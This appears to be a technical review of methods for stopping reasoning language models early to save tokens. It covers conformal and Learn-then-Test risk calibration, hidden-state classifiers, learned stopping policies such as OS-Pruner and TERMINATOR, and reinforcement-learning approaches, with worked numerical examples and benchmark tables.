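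Suppose full reasoning answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A stopping rule loses 35 of them but gains 15 that full reasoning gets wrong. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and the lost-correct risk is 3.5%. The fall in accuracy can never exceed the risk, so any limit on the risk also limits the fall. Dong and colleagues prefer to limit the risk because it isolates the harm from stopping, which the net change in accuracy partly hides.

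### Testing thresholds from cautious to aggressive

Trying every threshold on the calibration set and keeping the one that uses the least compute while losing at most 5% of the questions can select a threshold whose true risk is above 5%. A threshold with a true risk of 6% will lose 5% or less of a sample of 250 questions about one time in four, and a search through a hundred thresholds tends to pick those that passed by chance.

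Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its risk exceeds the operator's limit $\alpha$. If the threshold loses $k$ of $n$ calibration questions, Dong and colleagues compute

$$p_\lambda=\Pr[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k]$$

which is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer losses in $n$ questions if each question had a chance $\alpha$ of being lost. A small value means that an unsafe threshold would rarely do so well. The program certifies the threshold if $p_\lambda$ is at most $\delta$, the chance of error that the operator accepts. Dong and colleagues use $\delta=0.05$ throughout and mostly $\alpha=0.05$. With 250 calibration questions, six losses give $p=0.031$ and seven give 0.065, so a threshold passes with at most six.

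Each test can wrongly certify an unsafe threshold, so testing many thresholds would normally require a stricter standard for each one. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The program orders the candidates from most cautious to most aggressive before it sees any calibration answers. It then tests them one by one, each at the full 5% error level, and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

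Suppose five confidence thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.91 lose 1, 3, 5, 8 and 6 of the 250 questions. The program certifies the first three and stops at the fourth. It never tests the fifth, although six losses would have passed. Any order fixed in advance gives a valid guarantee, but a poor order can stop the testing before it reaches the useful thresholds.

Because the guarantee holds for all the certified thresholds at once, the operator can pick the one that used the fewest tokens on the same calibration questions, without a further correction. Dong and colleagues add full reasoning to the list as a fallback, which loses nothing by definition. The service uses it if no certified threshold used fewer tokens.

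### How many labelled questions it takes

The best result a threshold can have is no losses at all, and then $p=(1-\alpha)^n$. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, 58 questions are just too few and 59 are enough:

$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.049$$

With a 5% limit, the test can't certify any early stop on fewer than 59 questions, however good the rule. A 1% limit requires 299 questions, and a 10% limit requires 29.

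If an operator tests two families of candidates, such as thresholds on a signal and plain token limits, each family gets half of the error budget, 0.025, and the minimum rises to 72 questions, since $0.95^{72}\approx 0.0249$. With five families it is 90.

At the minimum size a threshold has to be perfect on the sample, which only a very cautious one is likely to manage. More questions leave room for some losses:

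| Calibration questions | Losses allowed (5% limit, 95% confidence) | Share of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 660 | 23 | 3.5% |

The gap between the last column and 5% is the margin the service keeps to be certain of its error bound, and keeping it uses extra tokens. Dong and colleagues measured this with LearnStop, a small classifier that reads the trial answers and has a certified threshold. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it saved 16.7% of the tokens when calibrated on 150 questions, 23.8% with 250 and 26.6% with 350.

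Splitting the error budget can also substantially reduce the saving when the calibration set is small. On GPQA-Diamond, with only 99 calibration questions, LearnStop saved 19.2% with Qwen3-32B when it had the whole budget, but 7.6% when it shared the budget with a family of token limits. One loss in 99 questions gives $p=0.039$, which passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.025.

### The choice of test decides the savings

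Dong and colleagues tested a cruder alternative to each part of their procedure. They replaced the fixed sequence with a union bound, which divides the error budget equally among all the thresholds. They replaced the exact binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average. The table gives LearnStop's average savings over 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

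| Test | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, fixed sequence | 22.7% | 39.8% | 59.2% |
| Exact binomial, union bound | 13.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | 0.9% | 22.5% | 53.4% |
| Hoeffding, union bound | 0.0% | 8.5% | 42.6% |

The union bound explains most of the 5% column. It splits the error budget across 101 candidate thresholds, leaving about 0.0005 for each. Even a threshold with no losses then needs at least 149 calibration questions to pass. GPQA-Diamond has fewer, so no threshold can pass there.

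Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin to the observed risk:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 250 questions and $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 7.7 percentage points, so even a sample with no losses fails a 5% limit. Meeting that limit takes at least 600 questions. Of the five benchmarks, only GSM8K had that many. On its 660 questions, the inequality allows one loss and the exact test allows 23. The exact test allows more because it uses the fact that the loss rate varies little between samples when losses are rare, while the inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1.

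A method that appears to save nothing under a guarantee may therefore just be using a loose test. The differences are much smaller at a 20% limit, but few services would accept losing a fifth of all questions.

### What the guarantee covers

With both numbers at 5%, the claim is that the deployed rule's risk is at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. This assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are drawn independently from the same source. If the kind of question changes, the risk can exceed 5%, sometimes by a lot.

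The 5% limit on lost correct answers is an average over all questions, so the losses may be spread unevenly. If a tenth of the questions are hard and all the losses fall on them, the rule can lose the correct answers to half of the hard questions. An operator who wants a guarantee for the hard questions has to calibrate separately on at least 59 of them.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single answer, and an answer lost to early stopping looks like any other. The operator can't find these losses in the service's logs, because the rule stopped the model before it produced the answer that would reveal them. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly auditing a sample of questions with known answers, on which the model also finishes its reasoning.

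Another problem with starting from a tolerable error rate is that it doesn't specify how many tokens a correct answer is worth. The procedure picks the certified threshold that uses the fewest tokens, so it will use up the tolerance even when giving up the last few correct answers saves very little. With Qwen3-32B and the same 5% limit, LearnStop saved about 470 tokens per question on GSM8K and accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which is about 16,000 tokens saved for each correct answer lost. On MATH-500 it saved about 43,000 tokens for each correct answer lost. An operator who values a correct answer at 30,000 tokens should accept the MATH-500 rule and refuse the GSM8K one, though both are certified at the same limit. The payoff formula from the start of the report would distinguish them.

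### Giving up on questions the model won't solve

Like CoDE-Stop, *Conformal Thinking*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), has a second way to stop, for traces in which the model never becomes confident. The program stops and returns the answer if confidence reaches an upper threshold $\lambda_+$, and gives up on the question if confidence falls below a lower threshold.

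A constant lower threshold would catch only traces whose confidence drops. Wang and colleagues make it rise with the number of tokens $\omega$, so that the model has to become more confident at a certain pace:

$$\lambda_-(\omega)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega-sB)}}$$

Here $B$ is the token budget, $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, $s$ sets the midpoint of the rise as a fraction of the budget, and $c$ sets its steepness. With $B=10{,}000$, $l=0$, $u=0.9$, $s=0.5$ and $c=0.0005$, the model needs a confidence of 0.16 to keep thinking at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.74 at 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.6 stops at about 6,400 tokens.

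Each threshold has its own loss. For the upper one, the loss is 1 if the program stops on a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than the lost-correct risk because it also counts wrong answers that full reasoning would have given. The two could differ greatly on a benchmark like MMLU-Pro, where models often fail even with full reasoning.

For the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the correct answer $y^*$. If the program gives up at step $t$ of $T$, and $f_k$ is the trial answer at step $k$, the loss is

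$$\ell^-=\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\mathbf 1[f_k=y^*]$$

This can be far too lenient. Suppose the program gives up at step 41 of 60 and the model would have found the answer at step 59. The service misses a correct answer, but the measured loss is only 2/20, or 0.1. If every abandoned question were like this one, a 5% limit would let the program abandon half of all questions. Long reasoning is most useful for questions that are solved late, so an operator would do better to count each one it misses as a full loss.

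Wang and colleagues set the upper threshold first, then hold it fixed while they set the lower one. For each, they add the Hoeffding margin to the observed loss on labelled questions and accept a threshold if the sum is within the limit. They repeat this for several signals: the model's confidence in its trial answer, the entropy used by EAT, the number of tokens so far and, for Qwen3-8B, a hidden-state classifier. They then choose the least wasteful of the accepted pairs of signal and threshold. For the upper threshold, waste is the share of the trace written after the first correct trial answer.

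They tested whether the limit holds with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025. In each of 40 random splits, they set the thresholds on 50 problems and measured the risk on the rest, for every limit from 0 to 100%. With the margin, the average test risk plus one standard deviation stayed below the limit. Without the margin, many runs exceeded the limit, especially for the lower threshold, which has more parameters that can fit noise.

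The test has two weaknesses. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin for 50 questions is 17 points, so no threshold can pass a limit below 17%, and most services would reject a limit that high. The margin is also valid only for one candidate chosen in advance, but the procedure searches through many. Wang and colleagues note that a union bound would fix this, but they didn't use one. The inequality is probably loose enough to make up for the omission.

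Their procedure also assumes that the risk moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, which fixed-sequence testing doesn't require. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) studies a closely related method that limits the expected loss. It proves that without this assumption the risk can exceed its limit by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$ for $m$ candidates and $n$ questions. For 100 candidates, this expression is about 0.3 with 50 questions and 0.07 with 1,000, so small calibration sets are again the problem.

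Wang and colleagues compared efficiency on four models, one of which also reads images, and found that no signal was best at every limit. The signal chosen on the labelled questions was usually the best on the test questions too. For Qwen3-8B, the chosen signal was always the hidden-state classifier. They had trained that classifier on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, nearly the same years as the AIME test problems, so its lead may come partly from problems it had already seen.

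The lower threshold is useful when many questions are too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA-Diamond questions so that Qwen3-8B could solve three quarters, half or a quarter of them within the full token budget. When it could solve three quarters, the upper threshold alone gave most of the token savings. In the other two mixtures, many traces never reached the upper threshold and used the full budget, and adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy. The researchers counted every abandoned question as wrong, so the comparison is fair.

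With a better signal, a model can meet the same risk limit using fewer tokens. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to give more reliable confidence, then applies Learn-then-Test with two thresholds on competition mathematics. All the models compared stayed within the risk limit, but the one trained this way used fewer tokens at comparable accuracy.

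### Certifying a hidden-state classifier

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as a tree that grows with each new idea. Revisiting old ideas doesn't add to the tree, so the program should stop when the tree stops growing.

Wu and colleagues can't observe the reasoning tree, so they train small linear classifiers on the model's hidden states. They average the last layer's activations over each reasoning step, compress them to 256 numbers, and smooth the resulting scores over ten steps. One classifier predicts whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now. Another predicts whether that answer would match its final one. A third detects steps that attempt an answer without adding anything new. Learn-then-Test then sets the stopping threshold on the classifier's score.

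They print one trace in which a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model is asked for the remainder when the 1,994th term of the sequence 3, 15, 24, 48, ... is divided by 1,000. The sequence consists of the multiples of 3 that are one less than a square. The model first reaches the correct answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, where the second classifier's score is 0.72. The score drops to 0.48 while the model rechecks its formula, then rises to 0.99 at step 41, when the model gets 63 again. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the model at step 38, and a threshold of 0.9 would stop it at step 41.

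To train and calibrate the classifier that predicts a match with the final answer, the operator needs only the model's own answers after full reasoning, not the correct answers. But the guarantee then no longer covers correctness, because the loss is the classifier's error when the program stops. If the classifier gives a 90% chance of a match, the loss is 0.1 when the answers match and 0.9 when they don't. Wu and colleagues also use one number $\varepsilon$ for both the tolerated risk and the chance that the guarantee fails, so the guarantee is very weak at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the loosest setting they tried.

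They used 1,000 hard mathematics and science questions, 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. In testing, the classifiers removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy for three models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. With only 50 test questions, each one changes accuracy by two percentage points, so the test can't show whether a 5% limit holds.

The classifier trained on correctness exceeded its error limits, because no threshold can make the model right on questions it never solves. The classifier trained on matching answers stayed within its limits below 10%. Its savings were much smaller on other benchmarks, at most 20%.

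In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) update the classifier during each trace. After every step at which the program doesn't stop, it adjusts the classifier's weights to push that step's score towards zero. Later steps with similar activations therefore score lower, and presumably only a real change in the activations brings the score up to the threshold.

Since these updates affect every later score, Zhou and colleagues certify the whole procedure, including the updates, rather than just a fixed classifier. They also treat the risk limit and the chance of failure separately. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% risk limit, the method saved Qwen2.5-32B up to 47.5% of its compute with labels for correctness and 40.7% with labels for matching answers.

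### Counting words of uncertainty

Without the total of 162, the age problem would be unsolvable, but a reasoning model might still write thousands of tokens and then guess. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, another ICML paper, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop the model on such ill-posed questions while rarely interrupting it on well-posed ones. The service can then reply "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing information.

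The signal is a list of 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". To find them, Xie and colleagues took 400 pairs of GSM8K problems, each with one complete problem and one with information removed, and trained classifiers to distinguish the resulting traces. From the phrases that helped distinguish them, they kept those that expressed uncertainty. The method uses only the text, so it also works through an interface that doesn't return the model's probabilities.

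Their first rule treats the phrases as arrivals in a renewal process, like buses that come at irregular intervals. From traces on well-posed questions they estimate the average gap $\mu$ between phrases, in tokens, and its standard deviation $\sigma$. If a new trace has $N_t$ phrases after $t$ tokens, the program computes

$$Z_t=\frac{N_t-t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

and stops if $Z_t$ is too large for a normal distribution. Suppose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens the program expects 10 phrases, with a standard deviation of 3.2. It checks every 250 tokens, which makes eight checks so far, and the correction for eight checks at an overall 5% puts the cut-off at 2.49. Eighteen phrases give 2.53 and end the trace, while seventeen give 2.21. This bound is only approximate. Phrases in a trace don't arrive independently, and the number of checks depends on a length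 that nobody knows in advance.

Their other rule has an exact bound. For each calibration trace, the program computes the density of phrases at every check and keeps the highest value. It sorts these $n$ values and sets the threshold to the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 traces and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. A new trace on a well-posed question is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that its highest density exceeds the threshold is at most 5%.

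This needs only 19 calibration questions, against 59 for Learn-then-Test, because its guarantee is weaker. The 5% limit holds on average over calibration sets, and a particular set may give a much worse threshold. With 19 traces, the threshold is the highest value among them, and the true rate of false stops is above 5% whenever all 19 values fall below the 95th percentile. That happens with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. It takes 59 traces to reduce that probability to 5%.

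Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on GSM8K and tested them on 12 models. On new problems of the same kind, the renewal rule stopped 70% of the ill-posed ones and 3.8% of the well-posed ones, while the density rule stopped 71% and 5.4%. With the density rule's calibration applied to other signals, DEER's confidence stopped 37% of the ill-posed problems and an entropy signal stopped 45%. A limit on trace length stopped 32%. Prompting the model to admit when it was unsure made almost no difference.

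On one other set, the rules caught fewer than half of the ill-posed problems, mainly because many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Both rules respond to uncertainty, so they do nothing about a model that has found the right answer and keeps confirming it.

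## Learning the stopping decision itself

Calibration sets the threshold, but the program still stops when a single number crosses it. Ehab and colleagues argue that any such rule is wrong, wherever the threshold is set, because confidence in the current answer doesn't show what more reasoning would add. Their OS-Pruner trains a small policy that runs beside the model and learns when more reasoning is worth the extra tokens. Other researchers train the reasoning model itself to stop sooner.

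### Comparing stopping with continuing

OS-Pruner uses the payoff from the start of the report: one for a correct answer, minus a price $\lambda$ for every token. Let $A_i$ be the chance that the model would answer correctly if the program stopped it after step $i$, and $L_i$ the number of tokens it has written by then. Leaving out the tokens already spent, the value of being at step $i$ is

$$V_i=\max\{A_i,\;C_i\},\qquad C_i=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{i+1}-\lambda\,(L_{i+1}-L_i)\bigr]$$

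This is the Bellman equation for the problem. The continuation value $C_i$ is the expected payoff if the model writes one more step and the program decides as well as possible from then on. Past tokens drop out because they have been used whether or not the model stops. The best rule stops at the first step where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing, $A_i\ge C_i$.

If each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, a 500-token paragraph carries a penalty of 0.05. Suppose the current answer is 90% likely to be right and no reasoning after the next 500-token paragraph would help. If that paragraph would raise the probability to 93%, continuing is worth 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88, which is less than 0.90, so the program should stop. If it would raise the probability to 99%, continuing is worth 0.94, so the program should let the model continue. The program should also stop if the current answer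 has only a 20% chance of being right but further reasoning would not improve it.

### How much a fixed threshold can lose

Ehab and colleagues prove that the best rule can beat every fixed correctness threshold by any factor, even when $A_i$ is known exactly. Their proof uses a small constructed example with a penalty of 0.1 per token. A trace is in one of two states with equal probability. In both, the current answer has a 5% chance of being right. In the first state, the model solves the problem after one more token. In the second, it writes eight more tokens and stops without solving the problem.

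| Policy | Payoff, solvable state | Payoff, hopeless state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Continue in both | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Continue only in the solvable state | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

A threshold on correctness must treat both states the same, because the answer has a 5% chance of being correct in each. It can therefore implement only the policy in the first or second row, and it earns 0.05, while the best policy earns 0.475. A bandit that tunes this threshold can't earn more than 0.05 either, because none of its arms can.

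The factor grows as the current chance shrinks. Write $\varepsilon$ for that chance. If the hopeless state runs long enough, the best threshold earns $\varepsilon$, and the ratio between the best policy and the best threshold is

$$\frac{\tfrac12(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}=\frac{1-\lambda}{2\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is 9.5. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and nine tokens in the hopeless state it is about 450.

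The proof doesn't depend on the per-token penalty of 0.1, which makes a correct answer worth only ten tokens. The payoffs are the same with a penalty of 0.0001 if the solvable state needs 1,000 more tokens and the hopeless one runs for 8,000.

The loss in this theorem is unbounded only as a ratio, however. Measured in correct answers, it stays below one half per question in this construction. The ratio becomes huge because the threshold's reward is close to zero.

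The best policy must also tell the two states apart, which a trained policy can't do if nothing in the text or the activations distinguishes them. And a very crude rule can recover most of the loss. In the rescaled example, a program that allows 1,000 more tokens and then stops earns 0.90 in the solvable state and at least −0.10 in the hopeless one, an average of at least 0.40. The theorem is a good argument against using correctness as the only signal, but experiments are needed to determine whether a learned policy is the best replacement.

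### Training on forced answers

Nobody can compute the continuation value of a live trace, so Ehab and colleagues train a policy from recorded ones. For each of about 40,000 competition problems, they let the unchanged model write its full trace. After every paragraph, the program collects a trial answer, starting it with an opening box so that the model can only fill in the result. An automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, so a trace with 60 paragraphs yields 60 graded stopping points.

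The policy gives a probability $\pi_i$ of stopping after each paragraph. If $r_i$ is the recorded payoff for stopping there, the expected payoff on a trace of $T$ paragraphs is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[\prod_{j<i}(1-\pi_j)\Bigr]\,\pi_i\,r_i$$

Suppose a trace has three paragraphs of 500 tokens each, and the model would answer wrong, right and right if forced to stop after each one. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each token subtracts 0.0001, the rewards are −0.05, 0.90 and 0.85. A policy that stops with probability 0.2 after the first paragraph and 0.5 after the second gets an average reward of 0.69. If it never stopped after the first, the average would be 0.875. Training adjusts the stopping probabilities to raise this average. Because the recorded rewards don't depend on the policy, the model never has to regenerate the traces as the policy changes.

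The policy is a small network made of retrained copies of the reasoning model's last two layers and a linear output. It runs once per paragraph, and the reasoning model is unchanged. Most of the compute goes into preparing the data, which took one to four days on four A100 GPUs, depending on the model.

Ehab and colleagues start training with a higher penalty for further thinking and lower it in stages, because a policy trained from scratch with a low penalty gets stuck at never stopping. They also discard every trace that doesn't finish within 15,000 tokens. These traces most resemble the hopeless state in their theorem, so the policy gets little training in recognising it.

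### OS-Pruner on three models

Ehab and colleagues tested OS-Pruner on a seven-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, on DRPO-7B, which is the same distillation trained further to write shorter traces, and on gpt-oss-20b. For comparison, they trained a classifier of the same architecture to predict whether the current answer is correct, and stopped the trace when its score passed a threshold.

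The table gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens. Each method keeps a single setting throughout. AIME combines the 2024 and 2025 problems. At the token penalty shown, a correct answer counts as much as saving 50,000 tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Full reasoning | Correctness classifier, threshold 0.80 | OS-Pruner, price 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | GSM8K | 88.7%, 1,219 | 88.2%, 852 | 88.2%, 532 |
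| | MATH-500 | 77.4%, 3,377 | 77.7%, 2,786 | 80.7%, 1,776 |
| | AIME | 48.0%, 9,873 | 46.0%, 9,438 | 44.6%, 7,969 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 93.4%, 278 | 92.4%, 237 | 93.1%, 239 |
| | MATH-500 | 92.3%, 1,126 | 91.0%, 1,004 | 92.3%, 983 |
| | AIME | 67.5%, 6,001 | 65.4%, 5,768 | 64.1%, 5,265 |
| DRPO-7B | GSM8K | 91.5%, 398 | 90.5%, 338 | 91.2%, 330 |
| | MATH-500 | 85.6%, 1,096 | 85.8%, 1,009 | 87.0%, 943 |
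| | AIME | 44.4%, 4,359 | 44.2%, 4,325 | 42.4%, 3,575 |

OS-Pruner does best on the 7B distillation, where it saves about half of the tokens on the two easier sets, while the classifier saves less than a third. On the other two models the difference is small. FlashThink, which has a separate language model judge whether the reasoning is complete, does about as well as OS-Pruner on gpt-oss-20b's two easier sets.

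On AIME, OS-Pruner does worse than full reasoning on the objective it was trained to maximize. At this price, gpt-oss-20b earns a payoff of 0.536 with OS-Pruner and 0.555 with full reasoning. Ehab and colleagues also trained policies at a price of zero, where a perfect policy would at least match the accuracy of full reasoning. On AIME these policies were 0.9 to 1.5 points less accurate than full reasoning. They stop some traces that would have reached the right answer, probably because the continuation value is harder to estimate on hard problems.

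The apparent accuracy gain on MATH-500 comes from how the model is made to answer. The 7B distilled model scores 77.4% when it is forced to fill in a boxed answer after its full trace, but 91.8% when it can write its usual response, where it often finishes the working. With usual responses, OS-Pruner at the same setting scores 88.4% and uses 43% fewer tokens in total, so it loses 3.4 points instead of gaining the 3.3 measured with forced answers.

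Stopping very early is even less effective with this model. At a price of 0.0001, the policy shortens the AIME traces by 64%, but the model then writes 5,220 tokens of reasoning in its response, so total tokens fall by only 14%. The savings persist with gpt-oss-20b, which answers when told to.

### A combined score that doesn't match its formula

Ehab and colleagues summarise each result with a score that combines length and accuracy. When accuracy falls, the formula they state is

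$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{tokens saved}}{\text{tokens before}}-7\times\frac{\text{accuracy lost}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Leaving the model alone scores zero. For each method, their summary table uses the setting with the best score.

On AIME, the chosen OS-Pruner setting lowers DRPO-7B's accuracy from 44.4% to 36.9% and its response length from 4,359 to 2,006 tokens. The score's first term, the fraction of tokens saved, is 0.540. Its second term, seven times the relative accuracy loss, is 7 × 7.5/44.4, or 1.182. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.64, but the table lists 0.17.

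The printed value fits a different formula, one that subtracts five times the plain difference in accuracy: 0.540 − 5 × 0.075 = 0.165. That formula also gives the printed 0.56 for the 7B distillation on GSM8K, where the stated formula gives 0.54. The mistake matters most on AIME, where the stated formula gives OS-Pruner a negative score for all three models at every price tested.

Choosing the best price separately for each benchmark also makes the methods look better in the table. For the 7B distillation, the price is different on each of the three benchmarks. A service that receives a mix of questions would have to use one price for all of them.

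The DRPO-7B policy can still be rational. It was trained with a per-token penalty of 0.0001, and at that penalty its payoff on AIME is 0.168, against 0.008 for full reasoning. It saves about 31,000 tokens for each correct answer it loses, so it suits an operator who values a correct answer at 10,000 tokens but not one who values it at 50,000. The payoff makes this tradeoff explicit, while the combined score leaves it implicit in a weight of five or seven.

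### Predicting that the answer has arrived

TERMINATOR gives its classifier the simpler task of recognising when the model has already derived the answer it will finally give. Nagle and colleagues label each finished trace by finding the point where the model first derived that answer. Stopping there returns the same answer as full reasoning, right or wrong, so the labels need no answer key.

It is hard to locate the point where a model first reaches its final answer. The number 42 may appear many times in a trace before the model derives it as the answer, and a Python function may be spread over several passages. Nagle and colleagues therefore had another reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, extract the final answer, mark the passage that first reached it and check that the passage contained it. They processed about 110,000 traces per model from mathematics, science and coding problems, and the procedure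 succeeded on 75% of those from Qwen3-8B. The traces it dropped had a median length of 5,691 tokens, against 3,037 for those it kept, so long traces are under-represented in the training data. In a hand check of 30 traces from the hardest benchmarks, 29 of the marked positions followed a derivation of the answer.

Every token before the marked position gets the label 0, and every token from it onward gets 1. Labelling only the exact stopping point would leave a single 1 among as many as 32,000 tokens, so a classifier that always predicted 0 would look almost perfect. The classifier, a copy of the model's last layer with a new output, makes a prediction at every token. The program stops the trace when more than half of the last ten predictions are 1.

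For Qwen3-8B the results were:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | TERMINATOR | Tokens saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1%, 5,037 | 90.7%, 2,425 | 52% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.9%, 3,792 | 95.7%, 2,716 | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4%, 14,499 | 69.4%, 10,970 | 24% |
| GPQA | 58.0%, 8,594 | 55.7%, 7,543 | 12% |

On a sample of MATH-500 problems run one at a time, the average response took 14 seconds instead of 33, including the classifier's overhead of about 11%.

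The classifier works best on easy problems. On MATH-500 the program typically stopped six or seven tokens after the answer appeared, close to the minimum the vote allows. On AIME it tended to stop too early when the answer came in the last fifth of the trace, which happened in 34% of the traces. That probably explains most of the five points lost there. On GPQA it usually stopped late, which explains the small saving.

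Nagle and colleagues also tried making predictions only at paragraph breaks, as OS-Pruner does. Average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 61.9%, and the program cut the traces to about a quarter of their length. They conclude that token-level prediction is necessary, but they used the same decision threshold for both versions. The paragraph-level version stopped far too early and might only need a higher threshold.

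Preparing the data took about 1,400 GPU-hours per model. By their estimate, a service that saves 30% on traces of 16,000 tokens would save that much GPU time after about 200,000 questions.

### "Correct now" and "safe to stop"

A classifier's usefulness is limited by the label it learns. OS-Pruner's rival classifier learned whether the current answer is correct. TERMINATOR learns, roughly, whether the current answer matches the final one. Dong and colleagues train LearnStop to predict whether it is "safe to stop", meaning that stopping would not give up a correct answer that full reasoning would reach. The labels agree when the current answer and full reasoning are both right, and differ mainly on questions that the model fails.

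| Trial answer | Answer after full reasoning | Correct now | Matches the final answer | Safe to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | No | No | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | No | No | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |

A classifier trained on "correct now" learns to keep the model going on questions it will never solve, and those traces are often the longest. A classifier trained on "safe to stop" can cut them at any point, because the model would have been wrong anyway.

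Dong and colleagues trained the same classifier on both labels and certified each version at the 5% limit. Averaged over their 15 combinations of model and benchmark, it saved 22.7% of the tokens with the "safe" label and 18.2% with the "correct" label. The "safe" label was better in 11 combinations and worse in three. The gap was widest where the model often fails. On MMLU-Pro, where the DeepSeek-R1 distillation of Llama gets 40% of the questions wrong, the "safe" label saved 23.9% and the "correct" label saved 7.6%. But the failure rate explains only part of the difference, because the same model fails 27% of the questions on MATH-500, where the "correct" label saved 22.3% and the "safe" label saved 14.9%.

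OS-Pruner's payoff distinguishes between stopping points that the "safe" label treats as equal. On a question the model never solves, every stopping point earns no reward and is penalised for the tokens used, so the earliest is best. On a question where the model finds the right answer and later abandons it, the payoff favours stopping while the answer is right.

### Should a policy give up early?

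Some researchers think models should be trained not to give up early. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a second language model to control a reasoning model that they leave unchanged. Before each step, the controller picks one of seven strategies, such as plan, explore, check or conclude, and writes the opening words of the next paragraph. Choosing "conclude" ends the trace.

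The operator sets a token budget, and the controller's reward depends on the fraction $b$ of it that remains at the end, which is negative if the trace overran:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\min(b,0) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The second line penalises a wrong answer that leaves much of the budget unused. Xia and colleagues argue that without this line, the controller could avoid the penalty for overrunning by stopping on questions it had not yet solved.

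This reward and OS-Pruner's can rank the same two traces in opposite orders. Take a budget of 10,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.5$. This reward gives −0.4 to a wrong answer after 2,000 tokens and zero to a wrong answer after 10,000. OS-Pruner's payoff, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, gives them −0.2 and −1. The short failure is better if the model could never have solved the question, and worse if another 3,000 tokens would have solved it. OS-Pruner's training data contain the rest of the trace, so its policy can learn the difference. The controller's reward covers only the trace it has ended, so the controller has to learn the difference by comparing several attempts at the same question.

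With the 7B distillation, the controller saved 37% to 57% of the tokens on five benchmarks, even after counting the tokens it used itself. Accuracy rose from 51.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024 and from 38.9% to 46.8% on GPQA-Diamond, but it fell from 92.6% to 85.2% on MATH-500. The controller can redirect the reasoning as well as end it, so the accuracy gains may have little to do with stopping.

### Training the model to stop by itself

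The other approach changes the reasoning model itself. S-GRPO, proposed by Dai and colleagues in 2025, uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to favour responses that earn a higher reward. According to Yue and colleagues, it inserts instructions to answer at several positions in one trace, much as OS-Pruner does, and gives correct answers a smaller reward the later they come. Suppose the first correct answer earns 1 and each later correct answer earns half as much as the one before. If the answers at four positions are wrong, right, right and right, the rewards are 0, 1, ½ and ¼, and the model learns to finish at the second position. GRPO, the method S-GRPO modifies, compares several separately written responses, so it gives the model less precise information about when a trace contained enough reasoning.

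*ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines training with an outside check. It first trains a classifier to predict whether the current answer matches the final one, using features of the trial answers such as how often the leading answer has changed and how fast confidence is rising. Used alone with Qwen3-8B, the classifier cut traces on medical licensing questions from 2,412 tokens to 549 and lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 76.8%. On MATH-500 it halved the length and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

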